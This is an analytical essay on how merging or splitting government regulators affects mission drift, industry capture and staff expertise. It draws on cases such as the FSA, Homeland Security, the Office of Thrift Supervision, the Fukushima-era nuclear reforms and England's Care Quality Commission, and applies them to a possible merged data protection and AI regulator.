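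Customers who have bought a bad pension or insurance policy complain to newspapers and members of parliament. A bank that takes too much risk may please everyone for years, because its loans are cheap and its profits high. In the early 2000s the FSA therefore faced much more pressure over the treatment of customers than over the safety of banks.

Carrigan and Poole describe the political scientist Sharon Gilad's comparison of the FSA with Israel's bank supervisor, a department of the country's central bank that had the same two missions and came under similar pressure. The Israeli supervisor saw itself mainly as a guardian of bank safety and resisted the pressure. The FSA wanted to be a world leader in regulation, had no strong preference for either mission, and took up the consumer work enthusiastically. It put substantial resources into an experimental way of regulating how banks treated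 their customers, and neglected bank safety.

The FSA had a system for preventing this kind of neglect. It ranked risks by a method that was supposed to divide attention between missions on technical grounds, without value judgements. According to Carrigan and Poole, the method contributed to the neglect. Any such ranking depends on estimates of how likely and how harmful each problem is, and both are hard to estimate for a bank failure when there hasn't been one for years.

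In September 2007, customers queued outside branches of the mortgage lender Northern Rock to withdraw their savings. The FSA's own review, published in March 2008, found that the agency had supervised the bank poorly. Later that year the government had to rescue much larger banks.

Gilad's comparison is useful because both supervisors had the same two missions but only one drifted, so combining the missions can't by itself explain the drift. But it covers just two countries, whose banks differed in more than their supervisors. It also leaves open whether the Israeli supervisor's priorities left bank customers with weaker protection.

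Parliament split the FSA in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising how firms treat customers, along with the soundness of thousands of smaller firms. Each large bank now had two regulators, which could disagree. The law requires them to coordinate, but it ranks their missions in the most dangerous conflicts by letting the Prudential Regulation Authority block an action by the Financial Conduct Authority that might threaten financial stability or cause a bank to fail in a damaging way.

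British banks hold more capital now than they did in 2007, but the increase can't all be attributed to the split, because international rules became stricter at about the same time. The split did make it harder to shift money or staff from bank safety to consumer work unnoticed, because they would now have to move between two institutions.

### The Department of Homeland Security

The FSA drifted under outside pressure, but a government can also use a merger to change priorities deliberately, as the United States did with the Department of Homeland Security. Congress created the department in 2002, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and 22 agencies moved into it. Many of them did a lot of work unrelated to terrorism. The Coast Guard rescued sailors, inspected ships and dealt with oil spills, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) mostly prepared for hurricanes and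 floods.

President Bush initially opposed creating the Department of Homeland Security. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) attributes his change of mind mainly to politics. According to Carrigan and Poole's summary of the paper, Bush came to support the department to avoid being on the losing side of a popular cause and to advance other domestic policies, even though his administration believed the reorganisation might make it harder to respond to terrorism.

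The administration gave the absorbed agencies new security duties without increasing their budgets, which left less money for their older programmes. If an agency with $100 million a year takes on new work costing $20 million, its older programmes lose a fifth of their money, even though its total budget stays the same. The president can therefore cut those programmes without asking Congress to repeal a popular safety law or close an office.

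Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* describes how, when the Coast Guard joined the Department of Homeland Security as its largest bureau, budget changes, new missions and the reorganisation itself put pressure on its regulatory work. A group of legislators from both parties had foreseen this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department, but they failed.

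Cohen and colleagues see a similar pattern in earlier reorganisations, including the creation of the Department of Energy under President Carter. They argue that presidents seem to use reorganisations to gain control over agencies, including work that has little to do with the official reason for the change. This explanation relies on interpreting politicians' motives, which is always uncertain. Many presidents would also have moved money towards security after 2001 without a merger. But an independent agency could at least have objected publicly to receiving new duties without the money to pay for them.

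The merger also improved coordination less than its size suggests. It left out the FBI and the CIA, whose failures to share information were among the main concerns after the attacks. The reorganisation also split up an existing agency. Before 2003, the Immigration and Naturalization Service both removed illegal immigrants and helped farms bring in foreign workers, and its staff had low morale. The reorganisation abolished the service and gave enforcement and applications to separate bureaus within the new department.

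### A new agency for a neglected mission

Before the 2008 financial crisis, US bank regulators gave consumer protection less attention than their other missions. Several agencies shared responsibility for it, and each also had to keep banks sound. The two goals can conflict because a loan with unfair fees is profitable for the bank, at least until too many borrowers stop paying. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, also ran monetary policy. Congress gave it power over abusive mortgages in 1994, but it did not adopt broad rules against them until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed.

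Britain's FSA neglected the safety of banks for the sake of their customers, while American regulators neglected customers for the sake of other goals. Knowing that an agency combined the two missions was therefore not enough to predict which one would suffer.

In 2010 Congress responded by creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over consumer protection from the Federal Reserve and several other regulators. According to Carrigan's dissertation, it was the first federal agency whose only task was to protect consumers in financial markets. The change split consumer protection from the old regulators' other duties and merged it into one agency. A government that thinks its regulators are neglecting AI could likewise move the AI work from each of them to a new body.

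Congress housed the bureau formally within the Federal Reserve, but gave it a director appointed by the president and funding outside the annual budget process. This protected it from competing missions but also made it politically conspicuous. The Cato Institute's review lists complaints that the bureau exceeded its powers and had too few checks. Congress overturned one of its main rules in 2017. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered staff to stop most of their work, and Congress nearly halved the limit on the bureau's funding. Opponents of consumer protection would have found it harder to cut off money for a small division within the Federal Reserve, although such a division might have done little that they opposed.

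Congress chose a milder remedy for bank supervision. It left the work with the Federal Reserve and created the post of vice chair for supervision to give that work more weight. Nobody held the post until October 2017, more than seven years after the law passed.

### Remedies inside one agency

An agency with conflicting missions can give each one its own division. Carrigan and Poole describe several ways to keep the divisions apart, including separate managers, offices in different cities, staff from different professions and computer systems that don't connect. Separation can protect staff from conflicting instructions, but it can also keep divisions from sharing useful information. If complaint handlers never meet the model testers, for example, the testers won't hear that forty complaints mention the same chatbot.

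Walls between divisions reduce the benefits of contact as well as the harm. Suppose that contact between the two sides of a merged agency is worth £10 million a year in better coordination but costs £6 million in confusion and conflict. A wall that halves contact leaves £5 million of benefits and £3 million of costs, so the net gain falls from £4 million to £2 million. A complete wall eliminates the gain, and the government has paid for a merger but still has what are in effect two separate agencies. Walls do help if the costs of contact exceed the benefits, but then there was little reason to merge the agencies.

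Separating the missions inside the agency is therefore useful only if it prevents more of the harm of combining them than of the benefit, which depends on where the harm comes from. If two missions compete for money, the agency can separate their budgets and still let the staff read each other's files. This is harder when the conflict is about the information itself, as when victims of an attack want to keep their files from the staff who issue fines, because sharing those files was one of the main reasons for the merger.

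Separate divisions can also create new conflicts. Carrigan and Poole cite a study of the US State Department, where different groups of staff came under different appraisal systems. Some staff resented what they saw as a loss of status. A merged digital regulator would face the same risk if it paid AI engineers far more than the lawyers who handle complaints.

Another remedy is a ring-fenced budget, which the agency may spend only on one mission. In the example of the 40 officials, the government could reserve half of the salaries for model testing, and the head could not move that money to complaints however many arrived. But the head also couldn't move it without permission in an emergency, such as the theft of the chatbot conversations. A rule that let the head move up to 10% of the money for three months would allow some flexibility, and if the agency had to publish each transfer, outsiders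 could see whether the money always went to the same mission.

Money is also easier to protect than attention. An agency's leaders can spend the whole testing budget while giving all their own time to complaints, or can fill the testing team with people no other team wants. Congress tried to protect more than money when it moved the Coast Guard into the new Department of Homeland Security. The law that created the department listed missions such as search and rescue and marine safety, required that the Coast Guard's ability to perform them not fall significantly, and required the department's inspector general to review them every year. Cuéllar still found the regulatory work under pressure. After FEMA's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress went further and required the department to keep FEMA as "a distinct entity".

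Ranking the missions avoids some of this trouble, because staff know which one comes first. The US Forest Service has to protect nature and supply timber. Carrigan and Poole report that it traditionally put timber first, and that this helped rangers in remote places make consistent decisions. But lower-ranked goals get less attention. The Food and Drug Administration built its reputation on careful approval of new medicines and paid less attention to medicines already on sale. Agencies may also rank their goals by convenience. The US regulator of workplace health and safety has spent more of its time on safety than on health because accidents are easier to identify than diseases that take decades to develop.

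One way to protect a lower-ranked mission is to have another agency watch over it. For example, before an American agency does something that might harm an endangered species, it must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which gives an opinion on the likely damage. A merged digital regulator that ranked security above privacy could have a similar duty to consult a privacy body before delaying a warning to users. That body would need its own staff, access to the relevant files and enough independence to criticise the regulator, so the government would have to rebuild part of the data protection authority it had just merged.

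## Whether merging or splitting agencies limits capture

An agency may also neglect a mission because the industry it regulates wants it to. Reformers have proposed both merging and splitting regulators to prevent this kind of capture. Either can help, depending on how the industry gets its influence.

### How an industry gains influence

An industry can usually capture a regulator without bribery. In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow describes more ordinary pressures. A large company can follow everything a regulator does and challenge any decision that costs it money, while groups that represent the public can afford only a few challenges. A regulator that wants to stay out of court therefore has a reason to cooperate with the industry. Companies also donate to political campaigns and lobby the legislators who oversee the regulator, so those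 legislators may put pressure on it too.

These pressures do the most harm when nobody with comparable resources opposes them. Unions and employers both lobby on workplace rules, so a labour regulator hears from both sides. When a company loses the records of a million customers, most of those customers are only slightly worse off, so few will lobby.

Congress has traditionally protected American regulators by putting several commissioners in charge and forbidding the president to fire them without good cause. Barkow thinks this is not enough when the lobbying is one-sided, and gives the Consumer Product Safety Commission as an example. She would also look at where an agency gets its money, what jobs its officials may take when they leave, and whether it can publish information that politicians will find hard to ignore. A government can adopt all of these protections without merging or splitting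 agencies.

Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, warns that redesigning an agency may be politically impossible once an industry has captured it. He proposes an executive-branch body to look for and document capture, along with laws that push Congress to act on the body's recommendations. He suggests that the executive could be required to carry out a recommendation unless Congress formally objected.

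### One target or several

A regulator that oversees one industry gets most of its information from that industry, and many of its experts come from there and return for better pay. An agency that deals with hospitals, banks, shops and AI developers depends less on any one of them. These groups also have conflicting interests. A hospital that buys AI software wants the developer to be responsible for the software's faults, so it may lobby against the developer.

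This argument favours mergers, but it assumes that the merged agency's staff deal with many industries. If its AI division has 50 people who spend all their time with the same six developers, they are about as exposed to capture as they would be in a separate agency. The merger also makes lobbying easier, because the developers have one agency head to win over instead of three.

The number of regulators matters less than whether a company must satisfy all of them. Suppose an industry has a 20% chance of capturing each regulator, and that a captured regulator always lets companies off.

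| Arrangement | Chance that a company escapes scrutiny |
|---|---|
| One regulator | 20% |
| Two regulators, and the company must satisfy both | 4% |
| Two regulators, and the company chooses which one to deal with | 36% |

The 4% figure assumes the industry has to win over each regulator separately. If the same minister controls both budgets and the industry has captured that minister, it may win over both regulators at once, in which case the second adds no protection.

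### Dividing the evidence

A formal model also supports splitting regulators. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) modelled self-interested regulators who might hide what they know in return for favours from a company. They found that dividing the work and the means of monitoring among several such regulators can make these deals less attractive and leave society better off.

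In an invented example, an AI developer's product may have a security flaw, a privacy flaw or both. If a regulator reports one flaw, the developer loses £6 million through repairs and lost sales. If regulators report both, it loses £10 million, because some of the repair work overlaps. The government rewards officials for reporting flaws, and the developer may offer them something to keep quiet. In practice the reward might be a promotion and the developer's offer a well-paid job, but the example treats both as sums of money because these are easier to compare.

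If a single regulator has found both flaws, its silence is worth £10 million to the developer, so the government has to promise the regulator slightly more than that to be sure of an honest report.

Two regulators could instead divide the work, so that one can find only security flaws, the other can find only privacy flaws, and neither knows what the other has found. An official at the security regulator who finds a flaw might consider hiding it for a bribe. Hiding it saves the developer £6 million if it is the product's only flaw, but only £4 million if the privacy regulator is about to report another. The developer knows which is true, but the official doesn't. An official who wants to be certain of a deal can therefore ask for no more than £4 million, so a reward of just over £4 million for reporting the flaw is enough to prevent the deal.

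| Flaws in the product | Reward needed with one regulator | Total reward needed with two |
|---|---|---|
| One | Just over £6m | Just over £4m |
| Both | Just over £10m | Just over £8m |

The saving depends on the official wanting to be certain that the company will accept. An official willing to risk a refusal could ask for £5 million, which a developer with a single flaw would accept, and the £4 million reward would no longer be enough. Laffont and Martimort therefore limit their result to offers that a company would accept whatever its situation. That assumption is reasonable for bribes, because a company that refuses one can report the official. It is less reasonable for a friendly conversation about a future job, which is easy to start and easy to deny.

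The advantage also disappears if the two officials pool what they know and make a joint deal, since they can then ask for the full £10 million. Coordination forums could make this easier by encouraging information sharing, but the risk seems small for most digital regulators because both officials would have to be corrupt and trust each other. They are also less likely to want the same favour if they answer to different groups. Estache and Martimort make a related point in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, where they describe government as many bodies, each with its own constituency.

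### Regulators that compete for companies

American banks can choose their regulator by choosing between a national and a state charter (a licence to do business). Supporters of this system think that competition discourages regulators from imposing unnecessary rules, and that a bank should be able to leave an unreasonable regulator. In 1974, Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns warned that regulators would compete by being lenient.

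The Office of Thrift Supervision became the best-known example of that danger. Congress created it in 1989, after hundreds of thrifts (savings banks that specialise in home loans) had failed. Its funding came from fees on the institutions it supervised, so it lost income whenever one switched to another regulator. In March 2007, Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, moved its bank from another federal regulator to the Office. Less than a year later, Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

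The Office of Thrift Supervision got more than a tenth of its revenue from Washington Mutual, its largest source. The bank had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites a congressional investigation that put much of the blame on inconsistent oversight by the Office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The two agencies argued while the bank's condition worsened, and corrective action came late. If JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the bank's assets, the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund.

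Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in its 2010 financial reform, and other federal regulators took over its work in July 2011. This merger gave banks looking for a lenient supervisor one fewer option, but they could still choose between state and national charters. Dependence on fees also remained, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which inherited most of the thrifts, is funded by them too. Fees can't explain all of the failures, however, because a regulator of mortgage specialists was bound to see more failures than most regulators when house prices collapsed.

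Companies can also choose their lead authority under the GDPR by deciding where in the EU to put their main establishment. Merging that authority with the country's AI regulator would not remove that choice, though the European Data Protection Board could still overrule a lenient authority.

### A test with rotating supervisors

When companies can choose their regulator, it is hard to show that one regulator is more lenient than another. If a regulator's banks often fail, it may have supervised them badly, or it may have attracted risky banks. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying supervisors that were required by rule to take turns overseeing the same banks.

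A 1994 law aimed to save state-chartered banks from two full examinations in the same year. As a result, state supervisors alternated with federal ones (the FDIC or the Federal Reserve), with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. A bank's condition did not determine whose turn it was, so if federal examiners consistently gave the same banks worse ratings than state examiners did, the difference had to come from the examiners.

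The researchers used examinations from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rated each bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern), based on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market risk. Only banks rated 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, so the study started with apparently healthy banks. Most were small. In 1996 the average bank that rotated between a state and the FDIC had assets of $95 million.

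Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who reversed some of the downgrades when they next examined the banks. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital. They also began to put their accounts in order as a federal examination approached, which suggests that bankers knew federal supervisors were tougher.

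Agarwal and colleagues found it unlikely that lenient state supervisors and strict federal ones were sensibly dividing the work, because the state supervisors kept reversing the federal supervisors' decisions. State supervisors also became even more lenient relative to federal ones when the local economy was weak, which was when careful examinations mattered most.

The leniency appears to have been harmful. States with a wider gap between the two supervisors had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay government aid from the financial crisis. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the rotation, because states differ in many ways besides their supervisors. In the abstract of its published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* claims only that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

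State regulators objected to the study. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the FDIC had made 65% of the downgrades at banks it shared with the states. William Haraf, then California's bank regulator, complained that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve system, whose own supervisors did well in the comparison. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) sent the researchers written comments, and the 2013 version of the study acknowledges its feedback. Possible bias is a good reason to check the work, but it does not explain why the same banks got different ratings depending on which regulator's turn it was to examine them.

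Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation for the gap. In January 2012, they listed capture by the industry as a partial cause. By April 2013, they had concluded that state supervisors were lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy, and partly because they lacked money and skilled staff. They found no support for the theory that officials went easy on banks in the hope of a job. A supervisor who spares a bank to protect local employment is not captured, but the bank gets the same treatment as it would from a supervisor who was. Rules about officials' future jobs would not prevent this kind of leniency.

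Before the supervisors began taking turns, both examined the banks in the study in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the tougher supervisor came only every other time. If a data protection authority and an AI regulator took turns inspecting a developer to reduce its paperwork, they might weaken enforcement in the same way.

### Taking promotion away from the safety regulator

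In the banking cases, every agency was supposed to restrain the industry. In three other cases, reformers blamed a failure on combining safety regulation with promoting the industry, and governments responded by separating the two.

| | US Atomic Energy Commission | US Minerals Management Service | Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure before | One agency promoted nuclear power and regulated it | One agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and regulated drilling | The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power |
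| Failure that critics blamed on it | Safety rules too weak to prevent or contain a meltdown | The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 | The Fukushima meltdowns of 2011 |
| New structure | Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety, with promotion in a separate energy agency | Separate agencies for safety, leasing and revenue | Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the Environment Ministry |
| When it took effect | 1975, under a 1974 law | 2010 and 2011 | 2012 |

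The Atomic Energy Commission had the clearest conflict, because any reactor it delayed for safety reasons also set back its own programme. Carrigan describes years of complaints in the 1960s and early 1970s before Congress split the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible only for regulation, but it took over the old regulatory staff. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived among the regulators.

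A split between promoting an industry and regulating its safety is not permanent. By the 2020s, many politicians thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was too slow and too strict. In 2024 Congress told it to update its mission statement to say that its work should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Congress stopped well short of making the agency a promoter again, but it did ask safety regulators to consider the industry's growth.

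In Japan, a commission appointed by parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. In August 2011, the government had first planned to merge the safety agency with an advisory nuclear safety commission and place the new body under the Environment Ministry. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012 with five commissioners in charge, was more independent than the body first planned. The reform merged the two safety bodies and separated safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power.

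The new authority wrote tougher standards, and power companies had to meet them before restarting their reactors. None ran between September 2013 and August 2015. In November 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The old agency had never made a comparable decision. But public anger after the meltdowns would have made any regulator stricter, so the change isn't due to the new structure alone. The economy ministry has also regained some power. In 2023 parliament let it decide how long reactors may keep operating, though the authority still checks whether ageing reactors are safe.

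### Carrigan's account of the oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service is the hardest of the three to judge. The usual account is that it went easy on oil companies because it collected more money when they drilled more. Investigators also found that staff had accepted meals and hunting trips from the companies. One employee said nearly all the inspectors had once worked on the same platforms and some had been friends with industry workers all their lives.

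According to Carrigan, the US Department of the Interior created the agency in 1982 to combine work that had been split between two others. The Bureau of Land Management had sold the offshore leases, while the Geological Survey supervised them and collected the payments. A congressional committee blamed this division for neglect, duplication and disputes over authority. The Geological Survey, an agency of scientists, was also so poor at collecting money that the government lost several hundred million dollars a year.

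The new agency kept the people who collected money far from the people who regulated drilling. In 2008, 56% of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4% in Louisiana, while 5% of its engineers and investigators worked in Colorado and 69% in Louisiana. The two groups had not fully linked their computer systems, and the offshore staff failed to pass on corrected production figures that their colleagues in Colorado needed to check companies' payments. This suggests that the offshore staff were not sacrificing safety to raise revenue, since staff with that goal would presumably have sent the figures.

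Most criticism of the agency was about revenue collection, which should have been the part that worked if the agency had put money first. Between 1986 and 2009 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, published 34 reports mainly about revenue collection and seven mainly about offshore energy. Congress responded by giving the revenue side more money, while the budget for offshore work fell by 38% over the 15 years to 1997. Carrigan grants that the agency's most senior officials, who dealt with both revenue and offshore work, may still have been willing to weaken regulation.

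Carrigan's evidence is less reassuring about leasing and safety, because a single division handled both and its staff worked closely together. He does not claim that this division regulated well, even though spills were historically low before 2010.

He argues instead that much of the pressure to drill came from elected politicians. In the agency's first 13 years, its staff testified at 21 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation, but in the next 15 years they testified at only one. A 2006 law ordered the agency to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for leasing within a year. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that modern oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". Public opinion had also shifted from 1991, when almost four times as many Americans put the environment ahead of economic growth as the reverse, to early 2010, when slightly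 more put growth first. An agency that put safety first would have had to resist Congress, the president and much of the public.

The hearings are an imperfect measure, since legislators may ignore a subject because it seems to be going well. But if Carrigan is right about the politics, reorganising the agencies could not have solved the main problem, because the same politicians would be giving orders to the new agencies.

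The split went as Carrigan's account would predict. The revenue office could move in October 2010 because it was already almost separate. Dividing leasing from safety took another year because the department found the two groups' work "tightly interconnected". Carrigan warned that the new arrangement looked a lot like the one that had failed before 1982. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement. This shows that a regulator with a clear mission can still carry it out poorly, though it is not evidence of capture.

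### Two regulators, or a regulator and a promoter

These three agencies all had a duty to help their industry grow, or belonged to a ministry that did. A data protection authority and an AI regulator have no such duty, so neither merging nor splitting them would change whether officials want a chatbot company to sell more. The nuclear and oil cases are therefore weak evidence against that merger, though it might cause other problems. They are better evidence for keeping AI oversight out of any ministry whose main job is to attract AI investment. The European Commission has a similar problem, because it both enforces the AI Act and tries to strengthen Europe's technology industry.

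A ministry that promotes AI will learn things about new products that a safety regulator needs to know. If the regulator is separate and reports to a different minister, it may learn them later. The government can require the ministry to share this information without giving the ministry a say in whether a product is safe.

When a government merges two regulators, the risk of capture depends largely on what happens to the checks between them. If the data protection authority and the AI regulator could each stop a dangerous product, a developer needed approval from both before the merger and needs only one approval afterward. The government could preserve some of that protection by letting an outside body, such as the one Bagley proposes, read the merged agency's files and publish what it finds. The merger removes much less protection if the developer never needed both approvals.

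How an agency is funded may affect capture more than whether it is merged or split. A regulator funded by fees from five AI developers, any of which could move its business to another country, would be in much the same position as the Office of Thrift Supervision, whether or not it also handled data protection. A levy on every developer that sells in the regulator's country, wherever it is based, would make it harder for a company to threaten to leave.

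## What reorganisation does to expertise

Even a regulator that can stand up to an industry needs staff who understand what the industry is doing. A regulator can lose some of this expertise when it is reorganised, because specialists leave during the change and managers may turn the rest into generalists. But a larger agency can also employ specialists whom a small one could not afford or keep busy.

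### The people who leave

In 2007 Britain merged its commissions for racial equality, disability rights and equal opportunities into the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Experienced staff left the old bodies with severance payments, and the new commission then hired some of them as consultants. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised this in 2010 because the public had in effect paid twice for the same expertise.

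A voluntary severance scheme open to all staff appeals most to those who can easily find another job. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff, including 20 AI engineers. If six engineers and four other staff leave, it loses 10% of its staff but 30% of its engineers.

Some of the clearest evidence on departures comes from a relocation. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved most jobs at two research agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, from Washington to Kansas City. Most of the staff told to relocate left the agencies instead. Both agencies kept their missions, so a conflict between missions can't explain the departures. For a while the Economic Research Service published fewer major reports and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture took longer to process grants. The Government Accountability Office found that both had largely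 recovered their size about two years later, but with a much less experienced workforce. Staff numbers alone would have hidden that loss. A merger that leaves people in the same city should lose fewer of them.

England's Care Quality Commission made staff redundant during a staff shortage. It opened in April 2009 as a merger of three regulators covering healthcare, adult social care and the rights of people detained under mental health law. According to the National Audit Office's *The Care Quality Commission* (2011), it made 250 people redundant in its first two years, at a cost of £16 million. They included 55 inspectors whose redundancy one of the old regulators had already agreed. Meanwhile, the share of vacant posts rose from 6% in March 2010 to 14% in September 2011. Of the 268 vacant posts, 108 were for people who registered or inspected care providers.

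A government-wide hiring freeze also contributed. It began in May 2010, and the commission did not get permission to advertise for inspectors on the open market until June 2011. It then recruited 102 people by November. Pay was harder to fix. The commission had inherited three sets of pay and conditions and created a fourth for its own recruits, so people doing the same job earned different amounts. It wanted to align the scales but couldn't get an exemption from the government's limits on public sector pay.

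### Inspectors who cover everything

For its first year, the Care Quality Commission kept health and social care inspectors apart. In May 2010 it gave each inspector a mixed portfolio, so someone who had spent years visiting care homes might also monitor a hospital.

Inspecting hospitals and inspecting social care call for different knowledge. The commission held about 500 pieces of data on a typical hospital trust but only about 50 on a typical social care provider, so a hospital inspector had to interpret a lot of statistics, while a care home inspector had to notice problems that did not appear in the data. Inspectors worked from home and usually visited all but the largest providers alone, so they had few chances to ask a colleague from the other field. Each was responsible for an average of 62 locations, although the commission thought 30 to 40 was about right. In March 2011 its own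 auditors reported that some inspectors did not understand risk well enough to manage their portfolios, and that approaches differed even within the same region.

The number of inspections and reviews fell from 4,288 in the spring of 2009 to 511 in the summer of 2010. The National Audit Office attributes the fall to causes other than the mixed portfolios. A new law required thousands of care providers to register again, and the commission moved inspectors onto that work to meet the deadline. The commission also had too few inspectors and did not plan to review providers until at least three months after they had registered. By the summer of 2011 the number had risen to about 3,500 a quarter, with the mixed portfolios still in place. The fall shows that a transition can disrupt an agency's work, but the auditors' findings are better evidence about expertise.

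The commission changed course in 2013, after a series of critical reports. It set up larger and more expert teams under three chief inspectors, one each for hospitals, primary care and social care. By 2015 it had made substantial progress but still needed to recruit and train staff, according to the National Audit Office's *Capacity and capability to regulate the quality and safety of health*. *Review of CQC's single assessment framework and its implementation*, which the commission's board requested in 2024, says the specialist teams inspected and rated all of England's main health and care services in about three years. Mike Richards, who wrote the review, was chief inspector of hospitals from 2013 to 2017, so this is partly an account of his own record.

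In 2023 the commission tried generalists again, replacing its specialist directorates with local teams that covered every kind of care (Dash, 2024, *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*). Inspectors formally kept their specialisms, but a team's mix of skills depended on who lived nearby. When a team was short of people, a social care inspector might have to inspect a mental health service. Some managers also had to check work in sectors where they had no experience. One former senior inspector told Dash that staff had "lost their professional home".

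| Period | How inspectors were organised | Inspections, reviews or assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 2009-10 | Separate health and social care staff | 4,288 in April to June 2009 |
| 2010 to 2013 | Mixed portfolios | 511 in July to September 2010; about 3,500 in the same months of 2011 |
| 2013 to 2023 | Specialist teams for each sector | About 15,800 in 2019-20; about 10,400 in 2022-23 |
| 2023 to 2025 | Mixed local teams | About 6,700 in 2023-24 |

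The totals for different periods aren't fully comparable because the commission changed its methods. In the late 2010s, about 90% of inspections were comprehensive, but in 2023 more than half covered only a few aspects of a service.

The second experiment is hard to interpret because, as the table also shows, about 60% of the fall between 2019-20 and 2023-24 had happened by March 2023, while the specialist teams were still in place or just being broken up. The pandemic had interrupted routine inspections in March 2020, and the commission was already short of inspectors. According to the Care Quality Commission's *Levels of activity, staffing and funding*, a chapter of Richards's review, the total number of staff in operations and regulatory leadership hardly changed between March 2020 and March 2023, but there were considerably fewer inspectors and inspection managers and more regulatory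 officers and other staff. Richards thought better pay in the National Health Service had almost certainly drawn some inspectors away.

The commission also introduced a new assessment method and a new computer system at about the same time as the new teams. The method applied the same 34 "quality statements" to every service, from dental surgeries to teaching hospitals. Staff told Dash that uploading evidence to the system was so slow that they could inspect far less often than before. One senior executive called the combination of changes "bonkers". The commission would have struggled with that software even with excellent specialists.

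The evidence that expertise suffered is mostly testimony. Dash spoke to about 300 people and received more than 125 emails from staff. Care providers said that inspection teams had become less expert and less senior, and that they no longer trusted the results. Providers may say this about any regulator that rates them poorly, and staff often dislike a reorganisation. But Dash found the scale and consistency of the complaints striking, and providers and inspectors had the same complaint.

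It is less clear that specialist inspectors made care safer. Dash cites a 2018 evaluation of the system with specialist teams by Alliance Manchester Business School and the King's Fund, a health think tank. Care providers preferred this system to the earlier one, but the researchers struggled to identify a significant effect of inspections and ratings on performance. Specialists did make the commission more credible, which matters because its ratings influence where people seek care and which homes councils will pay for.

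Richards's review recommended that the Care Quality Commission restore its sector teams and bring them together when it needs to judge how well services in an area work with each other. The commission has largely accepted this. By late 2025 it had moved its inspectors back into specialist groups under four chief inspectors, and in November 2026 it called the change "a major step" in its recovery (*Dr Toli Onon to leave CQC*). The commission reports that it completed 50% more assessments in November 2025 than a year earlier (*Rebuilding CQC*).

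But the recovery starts from a very low base. The commission's target of 9,000 published assessments between April 2025 and September 2026 is 500 a month, compared with about 1,300 inspections a month in 2019-20. *Five thousand care homes uninspected for five years, analysis reveals* (Eichler, 2026) reports that on 1 March 2026 more than 40% of England's care homes had not had a full inspection for five years. The head of a private inspection company, who has an interest in the regulator looking slow, compiled that figure, but it fits the official data. *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* reports that the share of locations the commission had never rated rose from 13% in 2019 to 19% in 2024.

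England has moved from specialists to generalists twice in fifteen years, and reversed the decision both times. Managers of a merged digital regulator would be tempted to do the same, because data protection and AI investigators both read company documents and interview engineers, and they would expect to save money by training one person to do both jobs. This might be fine for routine paperwork, but it would be much riskier to ask someone who has spent ten years on breach notifications to judge whether a developer has properly tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons.

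### What a larger agency can afford

The best argument for a merged agency is that some specialists are useful only part of the time. Suppose a data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency and an AI regulator each have 40% of a year's work for an expert on how attackers steal data from AI models. If each hires one, the government pays three salaries for 1.2 years of work. A merged agency needs only two experts, who would still have time to spare.

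Pooling also helps with surges in work. Suppose each of the three agencies needs ten engineers on average, but the number varies from month to month with a standard deviation of three. To cope with all but the busiest months, each might employ its average plus two standard deviations, or 16 engineers, which makes 48 in all. If the surges are independent, the standard deviation for the pool is √(3² + 3² + 3²), or about 5.2. The pool therefore needs 30 + 2 × 5.2 engineers, or 41 after rounding up, to give the same protection, which is seven fewer than the separate agencies need.

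But the surges may not be independent. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could keep all three agencies busy in the same week. If their busy months always coincided, the pool would still need all 48 engineers.

Some evidence suggests that larger regulators do better work. The political scientists Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty published a study of competition authorities in 30 wealthy countries in 2018. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, reports that they found a significant positive relationship between an authority's size and the perceived quality of its work. Bruegel takes this as a sign that scale makes authorities more efficient.

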